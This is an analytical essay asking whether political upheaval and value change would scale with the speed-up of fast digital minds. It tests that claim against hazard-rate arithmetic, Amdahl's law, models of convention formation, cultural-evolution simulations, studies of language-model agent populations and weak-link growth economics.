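# Does Political and Value Change Speed Up When Minds Run Faster?

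## Fast digital minds and the argument for faster upheaval

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters, defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. This includes software copies of brains as well as AI systems with quite different architectures. Digital minds interest people who think about the long-term future partly because they might run much faster than human minds. A program finishes sooner on a faster machine, so a digital mind on fast enough hardware would get through more thought, conversation and decisions in a day than a person can.

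Some writers expect digital minds to run at least a thousand times faster than human ones, and they see a political danger in this. Human societies occasionally have wars and revolutions, in which people can lose their property or their lives. If a society of fast minds had them just as often in its own subjective time, a human living alongside it might see one every few months. Whether that would happen depends on what sets the pace of social change. It could be how fast people think, or it could be something that faster thinking would not speed up, such as the building of factories or the passing of generations.

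The easiest digital mind to reason about is an emulation, or em, which is a software copy of a particular human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style but, if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. It would also start out with the original person's values and politics, which makes it a convenient test case for social change.

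Nobody has emulated a human brain. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50% chance that someone will have created one by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds likely or important.

### Why digital minds might run fast

The usual case for large speed-ups comes from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020). Computer clocks tick billions of times a second, millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and signals can travel faster through a machine than along a nerve. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions of times faster, "given a sufficient supply of hardware".

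That last condition matters because a brain makes up for slow parts by having an enormous number of them working at once. A machine with fast parts but far fewer of them uses much of its speed advantage just to catch up. Faster minds therefore cost more to run. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed at first, so that doubling the speed takes about double the hardware, and then more steeply as the technology nears its limits. An owner with a fixed stock of machines could run a thousand minds at human speed or one mind at a thousand times human speed, depending on which suited the work better.

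All this is a projection from the speed of components, and detailed brain models today run slower than brains. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, nearly 10 million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. GeekWire reported that the model took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, called this impressive because models with that much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. The human cortex has some two thousand times as many neurons. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, have since simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale of a whole human brain, using 11.2 million processor cores. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware bottlenecks at mammalian scale are memory and the links between processors. If they are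 right, the clock speeds that Shulman and Bostrom compare are not the main constraint on simulations of this size.

These results do not refute the projection. The Fugaku model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, and a working mind may not need that much detail. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey also thought that the first digital minds would most likely be machine-learning systems, which do not imitate neurons in biological detail. Still, nobody has demonstrated a thousandfold speed-up in a mind of any kind. It is a reasonable working figure, and it is at the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

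### Subjective time

Subjective time is time as a mind lives it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, take it to be proportional to the speed of computation: a machine that runs the same computation in half the time produces the same experience in half the time. With *s* for the speed-up factor, the number of subjective years that a mind lives per calendar year,

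subjective time = *s* × calendar time.

For humans, *s* is 1. At *s* = 1,000, a mind would experience about six weeks in an hour of clock time, and a five-year parliament would seem to last 5,000 years. Readers who doubt that software could experience anything can still use the measure, because the political argument depends only on how much thinking, bargaining and plotting a mind can do in a year.

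Running minds faster is different from running more of them. A thousand minds running at human speed for one year live a thousand years in total, as does one mind running a thousand times faster, but each of the thousand has aged only one year, which is too little time to grow dissatisfied with a constitution. Nobody expects a country of a hundred million people to have a hundred times as many revolutions as a country of one million. In the argument below, "lived years" therefore means years along one shared timeline, not the total across all minds.

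### The conditional and its premises

Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continue "at historically typical intervals, but on digital rather than biological timescales", a person would have to survive an implausibly large number of upheavals over a normal lifespan. They conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

The sentence is conditional, and Bostrom and Shulman do not claim that its condition holds. They attach no speeds or rates to it, and they present the whole document as tentative propositions that they are not ready to endorse with confidence. Their conclusion depends on the condition, because extraordinary stability is required only if upheavals would otherwise keep pace with digital time. If upheavals came more slowly, humans might get by with protections about as durable as the better ones they have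 now. Bostrom and Shulman do think that extraordinary stability may be attainable, for instance through AI systems built to enforce treaties and constitutions, and *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues at greater length that such institutions could last for millions of years.

Written out, the argument needs three premises.

1. Fast minds come to carry much of politics.
2. Upheavals arrive at a steady rate per unit of lived time.
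3. Human protections depend on the institutions that these upheavals shake.

Several scenarios support the first premise. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would entitle digital minds to political control once they formed a large enough majority. Because digital minds are easy to copy, that majority could form quickly, and its members could be replaced quickly too. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulations, most of them much faster than humans, with humans living comfortably at its margins. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a scenario that doesn't depend on votes, in which a regime copies a saved emulation billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police. The regime also replaces each copy with a fresh one before its views can drift, so this scenario supports the first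 premise but fits poorly with the second.

It is very unclear how soon any of this could happen. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), populations of digital minds could grow from almost nothing to millions or billions within decades, but the uncertainty is too wide to plan around a particular number. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected public support for full civil rights for digital minds to remain limited in the first decade, which makes voting look like a slower route than staffing. The first premise seems plausible in the long run, but it does not follow from the existence of fast minds, because a society could have a great many of them at work and still have humans hold its offices.

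The third premise concerns protective norms, meaning laws, rights and shared rules that secure the safety, property or standing of humans. Shulman and Bostrom argue that competition from digital minds could push wages below what a human needs to live on. People would then depend on property and transfer payments, and a digital majority would control the rules for both. That dependence is a real concern, but political upheaval does not have to remove every protective norm. France has kept its Civil Code of 1804, with many amendments, through two later monarchies, a second empire and four republics.

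The second premise, tested here, is proportional scaling, the assumption that minds running *s* times faster bring *s* times as much political and value change per calendar year. A revolution involves more than thought, so this is not a truism, though it can sound like one because everything a fast mind does happens faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a useful comparison. If every historical process sped up by the same factor, the same events would follow in the same order, only sooner. In practice some processes speed up while others do not, including human thought and learning and the fixed schedules of many institutions. The effect is like reliving the years from 1925 to 2025, with all their technology, while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

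The comparison bears on the second premise in two ways. First, an upheaval every couple of centuries of lived time would be no more turbulent for the fast minds than human history has been for humans. Upheavals would come in rapid succession only from the perspective of slower minds, which is why the argument is about protecting humans. Second, any process that stays slow might hold the upheavals back.

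### The arithmetic

Over 50 calendar years, roughly what a person of thirty has left, fast minds with *s* = 1,000 live through 50,000 subjective years, about ten times the length of written history. If they have one upheaval per 200 subjective years, they go through 50,000 ÷ 200 = 250 upheavals, or five every calendar year. The rate of one per 200 years is illustrative, not an estimate from the historical record.

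For a human to have a 90% chance of meeting no upheavals over 50,000 subjective years, upheavals would have to occur at a rate of about one per 475,000 subjective years, which is longer than the roughly 300,000 years *Homo sapiens* has existed. This calculation assumes that upheavals strike independently of one another, with a constant hazard rate (chance per unit of time) of λ per subjective year. The chance of getting through *T* subjective years without one is then e^(−λ*T*), which equals 90% when λ*T* is about 0.105.

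| Speed-up factor *s* | Subjective years in 50 calendar years | Expected upheavals at one per 200 lived years | Chance of meeting none | Rate needed for a 90% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.25 | 78% | one per 475 lived years |
| 10 | 500 | 2.5 | 8% | one per 4,750 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 25 | about 1 in 70 billion | one per 47,500 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 250 | effectively zero | one per 475,000 |

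A tenfold speed-up is enough for the argument. At *s* = 10, the chance of a half-century without upheaval falls from 78% to 8%, so doubts about the more extreme hardware projections, with speed-ups in the thousands, do little to weaken it. The argument does depend on the hazard accumulating with the time that minds experience. If it accumulates with calendar time instead, the first row applies at every speed and the chance stays at 78%.

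In-between cases can go either way. Suppose that only 1% of the hazard speeds up with thinking and the other 99% stays on the calendar. At *s* = 1,000, the expected number of upheavals over the 50 years is 0.25 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 1,000), or about 2.7, and the chance of having none is about 6%. The fast 1% accounts for most of the expected upheavals. This calculation assumes that the sources act separately, so that any one of them can set off an upheaval. It no longer applies if every upheaval has to go through a step that does not speed up with thinking. If that step takes twenty calendar years and upheavals have to go through it one at a time, then 50 years has room for only two or three of them, however fast the minds are. Someone who wants to resist the argument should therefore look for slow steps that no upheaval can skip, since showing that some things are slow is not enough.

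The second premise's assumption of a "steady" rate is also questionable. Under a constant hazard, a society learns nothing from its upheavals, so after 40,000 years and 200 revolutions it is as likely to have another as it was at the start. If each upheaval instead taught the society enough to halve the rate of the next, the average waits would be 200, 400, 800 lived years and so on, and 50,000 years would contain seven or eight upheavals instead of 250. There is no particular reason to expect halving, and a society could also get worse at keeping the peace. But no human society has had settled institutions for 50,000 years, so we can't check whether the rate stays constant for that long, and assuming that it does is a guess.

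To illustrate the third premise, suppose that each upheaval has a 1% chance of destroying the protections that humans rely on. After 250 upheavals, those protections would have about an 8% chance of surviving. Raising that chance to 90% would require cutting the risk per upheaval to about 1 in 2,400. The kind of security that Bostrom and Shulman want could come from making upheavals rarer or making the protections able to withstand them, but under proportional scaling either approach would have to work extremely well.

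### Three kinds of change

So far "upheaval" has stood for several things. Bostrom and Shulman's conditional mentions only wars, revolutions and expropriations. A separate proposition in the same document covers the fragility of values, and there they worry about propaganda and about cultural dynamics that AI shapes. It helps to distinguish three kinds of change, since a different factor may set the speed of each.

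Political change is change in who holds power and under which rules. In November 1917 the Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd, and the next day they abolished the landlords' ownership of land without compensation. Plotting and persuasion contributed to these changes, and fast minds could do both quickly. A long war, a shortage of bread and the movement of armed men through a city also contributed.

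Value change is change in what the members of a society consider good, fair or owed to others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman gave the opening of the professions to women as an example. Defenders of the old rules relied on factual claims, such as that women did not want to enter the professions anyway, although the ban would have been unnecessary if that were true. He thinks that better tools for checking claims and reasoning would bring much more change of this sort. Faster thinking should speed up value change if old values depend on bad arguments, but it may do very little if people mostly keep the values they grew up with.

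Institutional drift occurs when laws and norms gradually move away from their original content or purpose, and it can happen without a revolution or anyone changing their mind. Shulman and Bostrom in effect give an example. A government promises an equal basic income to everyone, including digital minds. Their numbers grow until the budget runs out, and the equal share falls below what a human needs to survive. The promise remains in law, and voters may still believe in it. The pace of the decline depends on how quickly hardware owners create new claimants, and it would be the same if all the digital minds thought at human speed.

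## How models of social change measure time

Anyone who builds a formal model of social change has to choose how to measure time, usually by deciding what one step of the model represents. The erosion of a basic-income promise may depend on the pace of hardware purchases, a religious schism on the pace of conversation, and a constitutional crisis on the dates of elections. The effect of speeding up minds depends largely on which measure the model uses. Change speeds up in proportion to minds in a model where upheavals arrive at a constant rate and time is measured only as subjective time. That proportionality fails, sometimes by many orders of magnitude, in models that combine several measures of time or in which the pace of change also depends on a society's size or age.

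### Steps that must all happen

Much political change is a sequence. Someone drafts a reform, parties bargain over it, a legislature votes, and then everybody waits for an election or a new tax year before it takes effect. Faster minds shorten the drafting and the bargaining and leave the waiting as it was. Engineers face the same situation when they speed up one part of a computer program, and they work out the gain with Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the original duration and becomes *s* times faster, that share shrinks to *p*/*s*, while the remaining 1 − *p* stays the same. The whole process therefore speeds up by a factor of

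1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

A reform that needs eight years of deliberation and two years of waiting has *p* = 0.8. At *s* = 10 it takes 2.8 years instead of ten. At *s* = 1,000 deliberation takes only three days, but the reform still takes just over two years. No further speed-up can bring it below two years, so the gain never exceeds fivefold. Even a small amount of waiting prevents proportional scaling. For a thousandfold speed-up in thinking to make the reform even 500 times faster, waiting could make up only about 0.1% of the original duration, or less than four days in ten years.

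The formula assumes that a reform takes a fixed amount of thinking. But a parliament that can hold a thousand rounds of talks in the time it used to need for one may well hold more of them, in which case the reform would speed up less than the formula predicts.

Amdahl's law gives the duration of a single change, but the argument about upheavals concerns the number of changes per year. An election every four years delays each reform that needs one, but voters can approve any number of reforms on the same day. If fast minds had hundreds of reforms waiting at once, the number completed per year could grow almost in proportion to *s*, although each would still take two years. A slow step limits the number only if changes have to go through it one or a few at a time, so anyone who appeals to a bottleneck has to show that this is the case. Civil wars probably have this limit, since a country can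 hardly fight several successive ones at once, but amendments to a tax code don't.

### Causes that each suffice

The earlier example in which only 1% of the hazard sped up with thinking had a different structure, because any one cause was enough to set off an upheaval. When such causes act independently, their hazard rates add up:

λ = λ_calendar + *s* · λ_subjective.

The first term covers causes whose frequency depends on calendar time, such as droughts and epidemics. The second covers causes that depend on how much thinking people have done, such as conspiracies and ideological splits. Its rate is per subjective year, so multiplying by *s* gives the rate per calendar year.

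Suppose, for illustration, that the two rates are 0.01 per calendar year and 0.0001 per subjective year. At *s* = 1, the total rate is 0.0101 per calendar year, or about one upheaval a century, and thought-driven causes account for 1% of it. At *s* = 100, the two terms are equal. At *s* = 1,000, the total is 0.11, or about one upheaval every nine years, and thought-driven causes account for 91%. The chance of 50 calendar years passing without an upheaval falls from 60% at *s* = 1 to 0.4% at *s* = 1,000.

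When social change requires a sequence of steps, the steps that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If 1% of the original time is waiting that faster minds can't shorten, the process can become at most 100 times faster. When several causes each add to the rate of change, the total rate has no such limit, even if the causes that speed up contribute only 1% of it at first.

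People who argue that some bottleneck will hold digital politics back usually assume, without saying so, that political change must go through a series of steps in order. For formal constitutional change they are often right. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. The assumption fits illegal seizures of power less well, because plotters who are blocked on one route can try another. Each route still has its own series of steps, though. The officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in April 1974 needed about a day for the coup, but thirteen years of colonial war had first turned many of them against the regime. Faster thinking would have shortened the planning but done much less to shorten the war. How much faster minds would speed up a seizure of power therefore depends on whether at least one route consists almost entirely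 of thinking and communicating. Among digital minds, a coup that required only the administrator accounts of a few data centres might be such a route.

Institutional drift looks more like a sum of rates, because any of several processes can cause it. A pension can lose its value because prices rise, courts read the statute narrowly, officials stop enforcing it, or advisers find ways around it. Only the search for loopholes is almost entirely thinking, but it would be enough on its own to erode the pension. Value change combines alternative causes with a required sequence. A person can give up a belief for any one of a dozen reasons, but a society's norms change only after many people have done so.

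The two structures can be combined by assuming that after each upheaval *d* calendar years must pass before another can begin, perhaps because the winners need to rebuild the state. The average interval between upheavals is then 1/λ + *d*. With the rates above and *d* = 20, the interval falls from 119 years at *s* = 1 to 29 years at *s* = 1,000. This is a reduction by a factor of about four, compared with eleven for the sum alone. However, the model applies the same pause after every upheaval, even one that fast minds carried out by changing passwords, which may leave little to rebuild.

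### Populations that have to shift together

Some changes happen only if many people make them at about the same time. Nobody gains by being the first to drive on the other side of the road, or by pricing goods in a currency that the neighbours refuse. Game theorists call shared practices like these conventions. Their models usually measure time in periods, and people can revise what they do in each one. If a period stands for a fixed amount of experienced time, minds running *s* times faster go through *s* times as many periods per calendar year. But the number of periods a change takes can depend heavily on how many minds there are.

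The standard example is *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993). In its model, a fixed number of players repeatedly meet at random and do well if they choose the same one of two options. They move towards whichever option has been doing better, so the population soon settles on one of them. In every period, each player also has a small, independent chance of "mutating", or switching for no particular reason. A lone mutant soon switches back, because the others still match one another. The convention flips only if enough players mutate in the same period to make the other option better for everyone. Given enough time, such flips are bound to happen repeatedly. Kandori, Mailath and Rob used that fact to show that, in the very long run, the population spends most of its time in the risk-dominant convention, which is roughly the safer choice for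 a player who has no idea what the others will do.

Reaching the very long run may take an extremely long time. Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, estimate the wait for a flip at roughly ε^(−*N*) periods, where *N* is the population and ε the mutation rate. Under their more exact expression for large populations, the chance of a flip in any one period shrinks approximately as 0.6^*N* if half of the players have to deviate together and each does so 10% of the time. With only 50 players, and one period per lived day, the wait is at least 300 million lived years. At *s* = 1,000, this is still hundreds of thousands of calendar years. Adding fourteen players would cancel the thousandfold speed-up, since 0.6^14 is about 1/1,300.

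Sandholm and Pauzner then let the population grow. Even logarithmic growth, in which a society gains a fixed number of members each time its age doubles, can be enough to make the flips eventually stop for good. If mutations are rare enough, the population almost certainly keeps the convention it started with. Over a finite period, the population needed to make a flip very unlikely rises only with the logarithm of the period's length. Fast digital minds would lengthen that period by a factor of *s*, but they would also be easy to copy, and in this model the larger population would matter far more. A large society of fast minds would keep its conventions longer than a small society of slow ones, even in calendar years.

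That conclusion should not carry much weight by itself. Real conventions do change in populations of millions, and economists have long cited the enormous waits the model predicts as a reason to doubt that its long-run predictions apply to large groups. The waits also depend on the mutations being independent. A thousand copies of one mind, all reading the same news, might well deviate together, and a software update could switch all of them overnight. In the model, they would be closer to one player than to a thousand.

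Other models remove the dependence on population size in different ways. In H. Peyton Young's rival model of conventions, published in 1993, one representative from each of several populations plays in every period and responds to an incomplete record of what earlier representatives did. A convention gives way when enough mistakes build up in the record, so, as Sandholm and Pauzner point out, the size of the populations doesn't matter. In Glenn Ellison's model, also from 1993, players meet only their neighbours. A few neighbours who switch together can support one another and win over the people next to them. The number of simultaneous mutations needed to leave the riskier convention therefore stays small however large the society is, which greatly shortens the wait. In 2014, Gabriel Kreindler and Young showed that an innovation spreads quickly through a network of any size or shape if it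 is sufficiently better than the status quo and people's responses are sufficiently noisy.

The wait is measured in periods, so where it does not grow with the population, a speed-up by a factor of *s* divides its calendar length by *s*. In this respect, Ellison's and Kreindler and Young's results favour proportional scaling. However, both concern moves towards a safer or better convention, and neither gives a reason to expect the population to leave that convention soon afterwards. On these models, fast minds would drop a bad convention quickly and then keep its replacement for a long time. A long series of upheavals would need a steady supply of new and better conventions, and the models do not explain where these come from or how fast they arrive.

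### Societies that settle with age

Upheavals may also become rarer over time, as in the earlier example of a society that learns from each one. *Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (Nicholson and Sibani, 2016) simulates a society in which this happens. Each agent carries two strings of 20 binary digits. One string determines which other agents it deals with and whether they help or harm it. The other, its strategy, represents techniques, habits or beliefs. Agents with helpful connections reproduce more, and all agents share a limited pool of resources and die at a constant rate. Agents can copy parts of each other's strategies, and they copy popular strategies more readily than rare ones. Copying doesn't change an agent's relationships until a random mutation occurs. The mutated strategy then also becomes the string that determines which agents its lineage deals with.

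A run starts with 500 identical agents. A few large cultures that support one another soon form, and the society then changes little for a long time. Then a "quake" destroys most of it within a short period, and new cultures take over. The stable periods get longer as the run goes on. To measure this, Nicholson and Sibani counted the established cultures at several points in 400 runs and recorded what fraction survived to later dates. For cultures counted late in the runs, the chance of surviving from age *t*₀ of the society to age *t* was about (*t*/*t*₀)^(−0.2), which means the society has to become 32 times older before half of them are gone.

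A decline of this form implies that the rate of upheaval falls as one over the society's age. Nicholson and Sibani do not write the rate down, but they describe the quakes as approximately log-Poisson, which means that they are spread evenly over the logarithm of time. A society then has as many upheavals between its hundredth and thousandth year as between its thousandth and ten-thousandth. If it is *a* lived years old at the start and runs at speed *s* for *T* calendar years, the expected number of upheavals is

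0.2 × ln((*a* + *sT*)/*a*).

Only the ratio of ages enters the formula, so it makes no difference whether age is in years, days or generations.

| Age at the start, in lived years | Upheavals expected in 50 calendar years at *s* = 1 | At *s* = 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.36 | 360 |
| Any age, at a constant rate of one per 200 lived years | 0.25 | 250 | 1,000 |

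The older the society, the larger the ratio and the smaller the expected numbers of upheavals. In a very young society, a thousandfold speed-up less than triples the number of upheavals, because most of them would have come early anyway. In a society 10,000 years old, it multiplies the number by about 360, compared with 1,000 under proportional scaling. But upheavals in the old society are so rare without the speed-up that, even with it, the chance of one in 50 calendar years is only about 30%. For a human who wants to keep a house and a pension, the expected number matters more than the ratio, and in every row of the slowing model it is tiny compared with 250.

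It is unclear how old a society of digital minds would be at the start. The simulation measures age from the start of the run, and a quake does not reset it. The society might count as thousands of years old if digital minds took over human institutions, or as new if they founded a community from scratch. In a new society at *s* = 1,000, about half of the upheavals expected over the first 50 calendar years would come within the first three months.

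I would be a mistake to lean on these figures.

The scaling law fits only the cultures counted late in the runs, so the row for a one-year-old society extrapolates well beyond the data. The simulation also measures time in generations, each long enough for the existing population to die off, so applying its results to fast minds means assuming that a generation takes a fixed amount of subjective time. Nicholson and Sibani present the model as a baseline that assumes largely random behaviour. Their one comparison with history is the number of car manufacturers in France and Germany between 1886 and 1981, which rose quickly, stayed high for some decades and then fell to a few entrenched firms. They call the resemblance only qualitative. Still, the simulation shows that if upheavals become rarer as a society ages, the expected number of upheavals can fall by a factor of a hundred or more.

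### Counting exchanges instead of years

A model in which culture slows down conflicts with the common belief that human culture is speeding up. Nicholson and Sibani suggest that the acceleration may come partly from measuring time in the wrong unit. People today have perhaps a thousand times as many interactions per year as people did in the Neolithic, when populations were sparse and news travelled slowly. If cultural time is counted in interactions rather than years, a modern decade contains far more of it than a Neolithic decade did, and change per unit of cultural time is much slower than it looks. They admit that converting years to interactions would be very difficult.

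Perreault's *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) compares measured rates of cultural and biological change, and both fall as the period of observation gets longer. This fits a slowing process, but averaging can produce the same pattern, because changes that reverse one another cancel out over a long period.

For fast minds, the proposal would restore part of the case for proportional scaling. Minds that think and talk *s* times faster have *s* times as many exchanges per calendar year, so *s* times as much cultural time would pass. This requires that additional exchanges keep producing additional change. Researchers can check this with language-model agents, programs that use a language model to decide what to write or do, because these agents can complete thousands of exchanges in a short time.

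Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language-model agents play a naming game. Two agents at a time, drawn at random from a group of 24, each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of only its own last five exchanges and no information that it belonged to a group. With three of the four language models, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15. The fourth and oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 needed about as many rounds as groups of 24, and so roughly eight times as many exchanges in total. If exchanges are the right unit of time, they must therefore be counted per member.

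Once a convention had formed, the groups generally kept it indefinitely, however many more exchanges took place. Each successful match gave the agents another reason to repeat their choice. With one language model, an agent that had succeeded in its first exchange repeated its choice 99.4% of the time. To overturn a convention, Ashery and colleagues had to add agents that always chose a different letter. The share they needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the language model and the letter the group had settled on. One group did abandon its convention unaided, moving from a letter that its language model tended to disfavour to one that it favoured, which resembles the one-way moves in Ellison's model.

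This is good evidence against measuring change in conventions simply by counting exchanges. It is weaker evidence about values, because the agents had no stake in which letter of the alphabet they agreed on, had very short memories, and earned points for agreeing. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

*Indirect social influence and diffusion of innovations* reports an experiment in which an innovation spread among human participants who could see either only their direct contacts or also people socially close to them. With the wider view, reaching about 60% adoption took roughly a fifth as many steps, and reaching 80% took less than a tenth as many. The same number of steps can therefore bring very different amounts of change, depending on what people can see at each step. Anyone using a count of exchanges to measure time would need to correct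 for this. Digital minds might differ from humans in how much they see of one another as well as in how fast they talk.

Agent-only social platforms come closer to an actual society. On Moltbook, the largest of them in early 2026, more than two million registered language-model agents could post, comment and vote. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs that this activity changed the agents. They split each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half and compared the average meaning of the two. The differences were modest, had no common direction, and were smaller for the agents that posted most. Part of that last result is probably statistical, because an average over hundreds of posts varies less than an average over five. Li and colleagues also mention small samples as a possible factor.

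Their other tests do not depend on comparing busy agents with quiet ones. Agents did not shift towards the kinds of posts that had earned them votes, since the results looked the same when Li and colleagues shuffled the votes at random. After agents commented on a post, their own posts did not become more similar to it, compared with posts from the same day that they had not commented on. Across the platform, words and phrases kept coming and going and the most influential agents changed from one day to the next, but the average content settled within days.

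*MoltNet* (2026), which analyzed 148,000 Moltbook agents over one month, contains the best evidence that interaction changes agents. After a post won many votes, agents posted more, and their later posts strayed further from the persona in their profile. The more they interacted, the further they strayed. They also converged on the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Some of the disagreement with Li and colleagues may come from measuring different things, since an agent's posts can differ greatly from its profile yet change little from one fortnight to the next. But the link between interaction and distance from the persona is what one would expect if exchanges drove change. It is harder to tell from a single month whether the change lasts. Posting does not by itself retrain an agent's language model, so anything the agent picks up lasts only in its stored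 memory, and clearing that memory would probably undo most of the change.

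## Experiments, hardware and distance as limits on acceleration

Language-model agents can exchange more messages as soon as they get more computing time, but faster thinking doesn't make bacteria divide or concrete set any sooner. Slow physical processes like these are the most obvious reason to doubt that change would speed up in proportion to thinking, and they do limit how fast technology and the economy can change. They may limit politics less, since a coup or a religious schism may need no laboratory results or new buildings.

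### Waiting for the physical world

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei imagines millions of very intelligent AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and lists five things that can still hold them back. Four are missing data, processes too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. The fifth, and the most relevant here, is the speed of the outside world. Experiments on cells take days or weeks, those on animals take months, and those on people often take years. Many experiments have to be done in sequence because each depends on the results of the last.

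Construction is slow too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse put the lead time for new power stations and high-tech factories at about one to three years, excluding permits. Their example of extreme speed is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took ten months. A chip plant is more complicated than a car factory, so its lead time is probably closer to three years.

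The table converts some durations into lived time at *s* = 1,000. The figures for experiments are illustrative values within Amodei's ranges.

| Step | Calendar time | Lived time at *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Growing a cell culture | 1 week | 19 years |
| Animal experiment | 3 months | 250 years |
| Tesla's Shanghai factory | 10 months | 830 years |
| Power station or high-tech factory | 1–3 years | 1,000–3,000 years |
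| Trial with human patients | 5 years | 5,000 years |

An emulated biologist running at a thousand times human speed would live through about 19 years while waiting a week for a lab culture to grow. Since hardware costs rise with speed, the owner would slow the biologist down or pause them until the results came in. Jobs that consist of thinking and talking involve less of this waiting. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, and he thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations partly because leaders could run faster than the people they rule. The speed-up would then be greatest in government, where physical waiting matters least.

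The risk of harmful mistakes also slows learning. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated practice and correction. The cars took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because their mistakes could hurt people and each extension of road testing had to be safe enough to attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever learning requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug testing to economic policy. They also note that electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to rebuild their plants around it and reorganise the work.

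Only some of this would carry over to a society of fast minds. A drug for humans would still need human patients, but a digital city could test a new tax for ten lived years in less than four days. It might also accept more risk than a human city if it could restore its members from saved copies. Narayanan and Kapoor put knowledge about institutions among the slowest kinds to acquire, but it could be among the kinds that speed up most once the subjects of the experiment are fast.

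### Weak links

Economists have studied what happens when some parts of production improve enormously and others hardly at all. The result depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, the tasks that improve least limit total output, just as a restaurant with one stove can serve only so many dinners however many waiters it hires.

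Imagine that infinitely fast minds take over tasks that account for a share *a* of the economy, and that nothing else changes. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *a*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this formula to all work that a person could do remotely at a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. With σ = 0.3, the value they use for the United States, infinite productivity in that third raises total output by less than 20%. The result depends heavily on σ. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, the same ceiling Amdahl's law gives, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

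These calculations assume that the set of tasks machines perform does not change. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines keep taking over new tasks, including research tasks, so automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If machines improve as they have across private business since 1950, growth is still only 2.5% a year in 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a human. Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when machines took over each task, and they call this measurement "heroic".

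People who expect more from AI tend to reject the assumptions behind the chain. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously the two camps take weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Its reason is that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

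This dispute matters little for minds running a thousand times faster than humans. An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, which such minds would experience as 28,000 years. At 30% it doubles in about 2.6 years, which they would experience as 2,600 years, still more than half the length of recorded human history.

Jones and Tonetti's weak links are mostly jobs for people, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten class. A society of fast minds with good robots might have few such jobs. Its weak links would look more like those that Aghion, Jones and Jones attribute to natural laws in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how much of their heat they can turn into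 work. Aghion and his coauthors also model a superintelligence. In their model, output explodes if the superintelligence can keep making physical work more productive, but not if physical productivity has a fixed ceiling. Which assumption is right probably varies from task to task, and growth models can't settle it because it depends on engineering and physics.

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may also delay the benefits of AI while bringing forward its dangers. Raising everyone's income requires almost every link to improve, but someone can do great harm by breaking just one, for instance by hacking the financial system. In the hazard model's terms, a collapse can have many causes, each sufficient on its own. Slow growth is therefore poor evidence that political shocks will also be slow.

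### Ways around the slow steps

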